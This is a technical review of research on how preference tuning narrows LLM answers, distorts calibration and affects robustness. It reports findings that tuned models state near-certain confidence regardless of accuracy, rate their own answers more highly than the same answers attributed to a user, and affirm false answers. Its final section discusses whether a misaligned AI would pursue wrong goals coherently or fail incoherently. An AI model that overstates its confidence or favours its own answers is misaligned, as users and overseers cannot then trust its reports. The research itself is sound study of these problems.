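On average, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Their wording often became more varied at the same time. For stories in the Think line, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in about 97 per cent of comparisons. A reader who asks for one story is probably better off with the tuned model, and the loss of variety appears only when someone asks again or many people use it.

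By contrast, the RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but their first answers to the GSM8K problems were right 50 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the final Think model.

### Splitting the loss

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from the narrowing of correct answers. They computed the mean distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, and then the distance between the correct ones alone. If tuning only removed errors, the second distance would stay the same. The share of the loss due to narrowing is therefore

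share due to narrowing = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the final Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for 65 per cent of the overall fall (0.061/0.094), and removed errors account for the rest. The table shows the same calculation for all six tasks, along with the shares the paper reports in its text.

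| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share due to narrowing | Share reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
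| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of shares show the same broad pattern but differ on MBPP. The final Think model's share there is 65 per cent, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Removed errors account for 38 per cent of the Instruct model's loss on MBPP, so the paper may have swapped the two components. Its code-specific measures also point to real narrowing on MBPP. The structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 in the Instruct model and fell only to 0.53 in the Think model.

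How much of a drop in variety counts as removed errors and how much as lost alternatives depends strongly on what counts as correct. IFEval checks only whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length, so answers with very different content can all pass. Errors therefore make up little of the variety on IFEval, and most of any loss will count as lost alternatives. On HumanEval, a program has to produce the right output. The base model seldom managed that, so its varied programs were mostly incorrect.

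The calculation has a further weakness when the base model is often wrong. It can use only prompts with at least two correct answers, so the base model's figure comes from the problems that were easiest for it, while the tuned model's figure includes harder ones. Easy problems probably allow less variety among correct solutions, which would make the base model look less diverse than it is and cause the calculation to underestimate narrowing. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model's accuracy is 18 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 1.6 per cent in another.

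The two components also add up less exactly than the formula implies. When 8 of 16 answers are correct, only 28 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two correct answers, so the overall distance depends mostly on pairs that include an error. The shares are therefore only a rough guide to which tasks lost mainly errors.

Removed errors cannot be separated from lost alternatives on tasks with no correct answer, which are the tasks where losing alternatives matters most. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the final Think model lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. Its answers still tended to contradict one another, according to a measure of logical conflict, whereas the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the Think model was expressing several points of view or was just incoherent.

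### When the most common answer is wrong

Developers can use variation by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time. If no single wrong answer appears more than 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common. If one wrong answer appears 50 per cent of the time, that answer will usually be chosen instead, and taking more samples will make the right answer even less likely to be chosen.

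On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but the final Think model gained only 0.4 points, mostly because it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off, which each got about 49 per cent of the algebra problems right at the first attempt. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as diverse, but this can't have caused the larger gain directly, because correct solutions to an algebra problem all count as votes for the same answer. The diversity more likely indicates that the model's mistakes were also scattered across different answers.

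On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception and that lost diversity amplifies the error. But accuracy also fell for the base model, from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent, although its answers were among the most varied. It hardly changed for the final Instruct model, from 8.1 to 8.0 per cent. A misconception can evidently win the vote without any collapse if the model gives it more often than the correct answer.

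The effect of tuning is clearer in how often at least one of a model's 16 answers was correct. This was true on 28.5 per cent of the questions for the base model, 19.3 per cent for the final Think model and 19.6 per cent for the final Instruct model. The tuned models' first answers were only slightly less accurate than the base model's. Tuning therefore made the answers much less varied without making them more truthful.

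### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Comparing a model with its base model shows whether it has become narrower, but not whether it is now too narrow. Judging that requires a standard, such as the variety of people's answers to the same prompt. The lack of such a standard is central to the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", the name Jiang and colleagues gave in 2025 to language models' tendency to repeat themselves and one another on open-ended prompts. They described this tendency as a long-term risk to human creativity. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

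Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 such metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from their own study, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it implied, with one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to the others.

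The broader claim depended on how similar the answers' embeddings were. Jiang and colleagues took a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, because answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of only about 0.11. But relevant answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The share that passed the 0.8 threshold was 20 per cent when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32 per cent when a clustering algorithm did.

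This stricter baseline explains only part of the original result, because the models did often repeat ideas. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs passed the threshold, 1.9 to 3.1 times the rates for pairs expressing different ideas. If those different-idea rates also apply to the original pairs, at least 43 to 52 per cent of the original pairs expressed the same idea. These figures are minimums because they assume that every same-idea pair passes the threshold.

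Nobody in this dispute has measured whether people would repeat the same answers less often than models do. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that favours it may be copying people faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants on three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the submissions as a baseline.

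The evidence that models resemble one another also lacks a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to a prompt from a pool of 1,250, written by 25 models, and found that they came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, and that the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if the models were fully distinct. Eight lies between these extremes, and it is unclear how many of 25 independent writers would be represented in the same test.

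### Models that vary too much

Surveys and archives of human-written programs provide the missing human standard for some tasks. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt match:

C = Σ p²

One measure is the ratio of the model's collision probability to people's. Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match. If people answer a yes-or-no question 80 to 20, theirs is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. A model that answers 95 to 5 has a collision probability of 0.905 and a ratio of 1.33, so it is too narrow. A model that answers 60 to 40 has a collision probability of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.76, so it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

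Skobelev and colleagues gave four small models a description of a demographic group and questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, so these models gave about a third to two thirds as many effective answers as people in the group did. The median ratio for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey.

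Smaller sets of examples could make matters worse. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one American survey rose to 2.22. Part of the explanation is that errors in learning a distribution tend not to cancel out. If people split evenly on a question, their collision probability is 0.50. A model trained on a few examples might learn a 70-to-30 split in either direction, and both give 0.58. Averaged over many such models, the predicted split is even, but each model is too narrow. The decomposition that Skobelev and colleagues derive covers the general case:

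average C of the fitted models = C of the target + variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p b

The variance measures how much the learned probabilities differ from one training run to another, p is the target probability of each answer, and b is the average error in that probability. The first two added terms can only raise the collision probability. The last term can lower it, for example when a model underestimates the most popular answer. For the 60-to-40 model above, the last term is −0.24, which outweighs the squared bias of 0.08.

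The researchers also compared the models with people on CodeNet, an archive of human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too narrow. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. But the human programs had all passed the archive's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have consisted of errors.

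These findings can be reconciled with those of Springer and colleagues, who saw diversity fall as they added fine-tuning examples, because in both cases the models moved towards the variety of their training data. The survey answers varied as much as the people who gave them, whereas the assistant-style data had a narrow range of content. More data therefore corrects a model's diversity only if the data has the diversity the developer wants.

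A ratio of 1 isn't enough to show a good match either. If people split 80 to 20 between two answers and a model splits 20 to 80, their collision probabilities are equal even though they favor opposite answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that matches the distribution of people's answers must therefore match their diversity, but the reverse doesn't hold.

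### Narrowing in simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models to predict how individual respondents would answer a survey, and the predictions usually vary less than real answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested whether this fault is specific to language models. Using a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people, they gave three models each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. They also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on answers from the same survey.

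For each method, Ku and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The ratio averaged 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67 for the three language models and 0.72 for the random forest. The forest has had no preference tuning, so they conclude that part of the narrowing comes from the task itself, because predictions from limited information tend towards the population average.

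The arithmetic supports this explanation. If what a researcher knows about the respondents explains half the variance in their answers, even the best guesses will have only half the variance of the true answers. Their standard deviation will be √0.5, or about 0.71, times the true one. Researchers should accept this narrowing if they want the most accurate prediction for each person, but to get realistic variety they need to draw from the whole range of plausible answers.

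A higher ratio did not always mean better predictions. On a question about independence from or unification with China, two of the language models varied more than the respondents did, with ratios of 1.12 and 1.24. The language models averaged 23 per cent accuracy on that question, compared with 56 per cent for the random forest, whose ratio was 0.69. The prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which may have helped the language models produce a realistic spread.

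Ku and colleagues also tested versions of the models without their trained tendency to refuse requests. The ratio rose slightly for one model, from 0.85 to 0.90, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for the other two. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to be a general cause of the narrowing.

### Whether lost alternatives are still reachable

An answer that no longer appears in repeated samples may still appear when a user asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses alternative perspectives when the prompt doesn't specify one, from steerability, the model's ability to adopt a perspective on request. For example, a model that suggests recipes with meat by default does little harm if it switches as soon as the user mentions being vegan.

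The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of six cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. Each training question described an everyday decision and offered one reasonable action for each side. On new questions, the models soon chose the trained side almost every time by default. For a while they could still answer from the other side when instructed to, but with further training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless. The same thing happened on topics absent from the training data. The models could follow such instructions for longer when they answered in their own words, but eventually this ability declined too.

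Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models had lost the opposing view or still had it but did not express it. They described one side of a value and asked the models which of the two actions matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the matching action. They then gave the final Llama models, which had almost no steerability left, a little extra training on this recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

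The quick recovery suggests that the training had made the other view hard to reach without erasing it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt. The experiment is also harsher than ordinary preference tuning because all the training pushed in one direction. It still shows that default answers and steerability can change separately, so a developer needs to measure both. For chronic pain, that means checking which treatments the model suggests by default, and whether it gives sound advice on the others when a user says the first suggestion didn't work.

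Removing a model's reasoning is a less promising way to recover variety. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly and report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their figures contradict this on the three summarization tasks, where the distance between the final model's answers roughly doubled. But the summaries got worse. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a judge model preferred them to the reference summary about 50 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent. Diversity barely changed on most other tasks.

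Ordinary rewording of the prompt can also change measured diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. On average, each produced more diverse output than the plain prompt, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. Schaeffer and colleagues present this as evidence against Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that a general solution has to come from training.

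The evidence that the prompts produced new ideas is weaker. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4 with the two strongest prompts, but this change was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Those answers might contain ideas too unusual for the labels, or ordinary ideas in obscure language. The researchers did not assess quality, so the new prompts may have made some of the metaphors worse.

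## Calibration: when identical answers hide uncertainty

Variation between answers can also show a model's uncertainty. If a user asks ten times when a battle took place and the model gives three different years, the user can tell that the model is uncertain. An intervention that makes the model give the same year every time removes this warning, whether or not the year is right.

### Calibration and its error

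Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model shows and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 per cent of the questions where it shows 70 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

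where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 answers come with 90 per cent confidence but only 75 per cent of them are right, and the other 40 come with 60 per cent confidence and 60 per cent of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is uninformative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model has no calibration error if it always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though this gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than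 guessing.

Three signals can indicate a model's confidence. The first is the probability it gives to a token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question. The second is agreement between repeated samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. (Semantic entropy uses the same kind of groups but measures how evenly the answers are spread across them.) The third is the confidence the model states, in words such as "probably" or as a percentage. An intervention can change one of these signals without changing the others.

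### One hundred questions with two options

Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 two-option questions and gives its preferred answer a probability of 70 per cent every time. The preferred answer is right on 70 of the questions. If the model samples its answers, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, or 58 per cent. An intervention that makes it always give the preferred answer raises its accuracy to 70 per cent. The table also shows a milder intervention that doubles the raw scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

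| | Accuracy of a single answer | Agreement on the preferred answer | Accuracy of the preferred answer | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Raw scores doubled | 64% | 84% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Always the preferred answer | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Someone who wants a single answer is better off after the intervention. But the intervention added no knowledge, since the model's preferred answers are the same, and agreement between samples is now 30 points above accuracy. A developer who treated agreement as confidence would wrongly conclude that the model was certain of every answer.

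Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model's raw scores, so anyone with access to them can still recover the original 70 per cent. Training that sharpens the distribution, as preference tuning tends to do, changes the raw scores themselves, so they may no longer show the original uncertainty.

### What tuning does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the pretraining objective, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that followed. If a model gave its preferred answers 70 per cent probability but only 60 per cent of them were right, it could reduce the penalty by moving some probability to other answers. Pretraining should find such easy gains, provided the model can predict how likely it is to reach each answer before it starts writing. Preference tuning and reinforcement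 learning have other objectives, so this argument gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated after that training.

More than 650 tests on four families of models largely fit this account. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while many tuned models were overconfident. Among three Mistral models from the same lineage, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation.

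Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be too low for its accuracy as well as too high. When base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others. Making these models answer more consistently would bring agreement closer to accuracy, so lower sampling variance would improve calibration here.

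Token probabilities show a similar loss after tuning. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the calibration curve was close to ideal before post-training and further from it afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Tuned models in their usual chat format averaged 72.9 per cent accuracy, up from 68.1 for the base models, but their calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The error rose in all six models, from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the increase remained without the chat format, which suggests that the training was the main cause.

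### When ten samples give one answer

A method that estimates uncertainty from the differences between samples stops working when the samples don't differ. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens by asking a tuned Qwen3 model 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions on which majority voting also failed. Liu drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, each at most 40 tokens long, and clustered them by similarity. Comparing pairs of neighbouring letters put all ten answers in one cluster on 40 per cent of the questions, and comparing embeddings did so on 79 per cent.

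On the 40 per cent, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for telling wrong answers from right ones, because the entropy of a single cluster is zero by definition, whether the answer is right or wrong. Token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token within one answer, still had an AUROC of 0.603. It can be above zero even when every answer has the same meaning, because a model may be uncertain about the next token at several points and still reach that meaning each time. Some of this uncertainty concerns only the wording, so token entropy is an imprecise signal.

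A score of 0.603 is a modest improvement on guessing. On the questions where the answers formed several clusters, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572, so neither signal was much use on this benchmark even when the answers varied. Token entropy did better on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, at 0.724. But response length alone scored 0.849 there, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard.

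The share of questions whose answers form one cluster depends heavily on how the evaluator decides whether two answers match. Liu compared several methods on the first 200 questions.

| Rule for putting answers in the same cluster | Questions with one cluster |
|---|---|
| Each answer implies the other, according to a language model | 6–9% |
| At least 40% of their letter pairs are shared | 28.5% |
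| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 18% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.70 | 95.5% |

(For both letter pairs and embeddings, the paper's main text has the share rising as the threshold gets stricter, while the appendix has it falling. The appendix must be right, because a stricter threshold merges fewer answers.)

Liu argues that the implication test splits answers that make the same point with different supporting details. This is plausible, but embeddings can make the opposite error. The metaphors about time showed that answers with different ideas can have similar embeddings, so a low threshold can merge answers just because they share a topic. The true share of collapsed questions probably lies between the extremes, and these results can't narrow the range much further.

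Results from a second embedding model are inconclusive. On 50 questions answered by a Mistral model, it put all ten answers in one cluster 92 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the first. But the two embedding models' cluster counts for each question correlated at only 0.033. Liu interprets the low correlation as independent confirmation of the collapse. It could also mean that the two models found collapse on different questions, although a low correlation is expected when most of the counts are one.

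The limit on answer length matters too. When Liu raised it from 40 to 200 tokens on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single letter-pair cluster fell from 32 to 8 per cent. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so part of this drop may reflect differences in wording rather than meaning.

The comparison between base and tuned models is firmer because it applies one method to both. With letter pairs, the share was 1 per cent for the Qwen3 base model and 28.5 per cent for the tuned one. Other tuned models collapsed much less, with 5.5 per cent for a small Llama model and 1 per cent for a Mistral model. Liu blames direct preference optimisation because, in one lineage, the share rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 4 per cent after preference tuning. But the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage,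 from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01, so supervised fine-tuning also played a part.

### The case for saying "probably"

A model that gives the same answer every time may be doing what its developers intended. A comment on Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the post by janus that popularised the term for language models, made this case for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model puts the chance at 80 per cent, it should reply "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times in five and "no" otherwise. Most users see only one reply, so those who got "no" would be misinformed without knowing it.

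On the 100 questions, a model doing this gives its preferred answer every time and adds that it is about 70 per cent likely to be right. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, which matches its stated confidence, and its sampling variance is zero. The user loses no information and no longer needs to ask ten times. A model that gave the same answers but called them certain would have the same accuracy and variance, but a calibration error of 0.30.

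The commenter conceded that text-davinci-002 was probably not capable enough for this and would output "yes" every time. They also noted that variation remains useful when a user wants to choose among several answers or a developer takes a majority vote.

Questions differ in difficulty, so a useful stated confidence varies little across repeated samples of the same question but widely across different questions. An intervention that reduces both kinds of variance makes stated confidence more repeatable but less informative.

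### Stated confidence that barely varies

Without special training, many models state nearly the same confidence whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small instruction-tuned models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated at least 95 per cent confidence on 91.7 per cent of the questions, although most models answered only 59 to 76 per cent correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50 per cent. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The lower ratings therefore carried some information, but they were rare.

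Cacioli used one simple prompt and greedy decoding, and larger models or better prompts may give better results. The models also seemed to have more information than they stated, since their average confidence was lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. It found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' internal activations, but the direction that encodes this estimate was almost unrelated to the direction that controls stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

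Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option of a multiple-choice question as either the model's own answer or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Across the six open models, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was attributed to the model, and ratings in words, converted to the same scale, were 27 points higher. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

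Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 per cent. For the model's own answers, the average total was between 198 and 315 per cent, depending on how the researchers asked. Attributing the answers to the user reduced it to between 135 and 243 per cent. Developers can easily make this change, but it still leaves the models overconfident.

On TruthfulQA, where agreement between samples failed most often, Liu also asked the model whether its answers were true, but this didn't help. The model answered yes for 89.7 per cent of them, and the AUROC was 0.427, worse than guessing.

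### Training models to report uncertainty

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives it no reason to, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misstated confidence. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

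where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. On the 100 questions, the preferred answer gets an average reward of 0.49 when the model states 70 per cent and 0.40 when it states 100 per cent. The other answer gets at most 0.09. The best policy under this reward is thus the same as always saying "probably", except that the model states 70 per cent instead of using the word.

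Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
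| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. It also more than halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, though the error there remained much higher than on HotpotQA. When the model reassessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little, and developers should want this kind of low variance. On unfamiliar tasks, however, it still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to state its confidence, most of its errors came with low confidence.

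Variation between answers can still be useful when a model states its confidence. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers per question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Weighted voting would not help a model that always gave the same answer.

The training can work poorly if the model's stated confidence hardly varies beforehand. Wang and colleagues found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens rare confidence values slowly, just as it does rare answers. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right but states 95 per cent confidence 99 times in 100, and 50 per cent once. The push towards 50 per cent is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time.

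After RLCR training, one of these models was 39.1 per cent less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy overall, but still fell too little on the harder problems.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the success rate is 60 per cent, right answers get a target of 80 per cent and wrong ones 30 per cent, so the average target is still 60 per cent. They then choose training examples so that every level of confidence is equally common. In effect, the method uses differences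 between repeated attempts to teach the model how much confidence to state in a single answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the subject it trained on, and eight others.

| | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
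| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On the other tasks, CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence moved closer to its average accuracy but became a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong, so a developer needs to look at both measures.

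## Robustness: low error, indifference to what is irrelevant, response to what is relevant

Robustness requires low error, indifference to irrelevant changes and a response to relevant ones. A model that changes its answer when a user rewords the question is not robust, even if it states its confidence accurately.

A model can have low variance and still fail on any of these points. On the honesty test, it might give the same misleading answer to a scenario every time. It might answer each scenario identically across repetitions but become evasive when the user writes less formally. Or it might attach the same disclaimer to every answer, whether or not the answer needs one. A developer who only repeated each prompt would measure no sampling variance in any of these cases.

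### Error, bias and variance

When answers are numbers and the correct value is t, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

Here x is an answer and m is the average answer. The term (m − t)² is the squared bias, or systematic error, which stays the same however often the developer repeats the question. The rest is variance, so squared error = bias² + variance. The table shows this split for several sets of answers when the target is 5.

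| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Variance share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 100% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 14% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 4.9, 5, 5.1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 100% |

If the correct answer is 5, an intervention that turned the answers 3, 5, 7 into 3, 3, 3 would eliminate the variance but raise the mean squared error from 2.67 to 4. Turning them into 4, 4, 4 would also eliminate the variance, and would lower the error to 1 despite introducing a bias. The 4s are better for someone who sees only one answer, but worse for someone who can average three or more. The average of three independent draws from 3, 5, 7 has an expected squared error of 0.89, and more draws reduce it further, whereas averaging 4s leaves the error at 1.

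### Consistent and scattered errors

The same decomposition is central to a dispute about how advanced AI systems will fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the common fear of a misaligned AI single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal assumes that very intelligent systems behave very coherently. People are intelligent but often behave inconsistently, so AI might also fail by being what he called a "hot mess".

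Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by measuring what share of models' errors comes from variance. They call this share error-incoherence and compute it over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes show no consistent direction. The evaluation covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams (MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions), on SWE-Bench, where models fix faults in real software, and on questions about safety. Each question generally had at least 30 samples. For the two exams, each sample had different worked examples in its prompt, so the variance comes from both the prompts and sampling.

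Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason longer on harder questions. The researchers therefore also split each question's samples at their median length. On GPQA and SWE-Bench, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although the two groups scored about equally well.

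A model may reason longer in the attempts where it has already become confused, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

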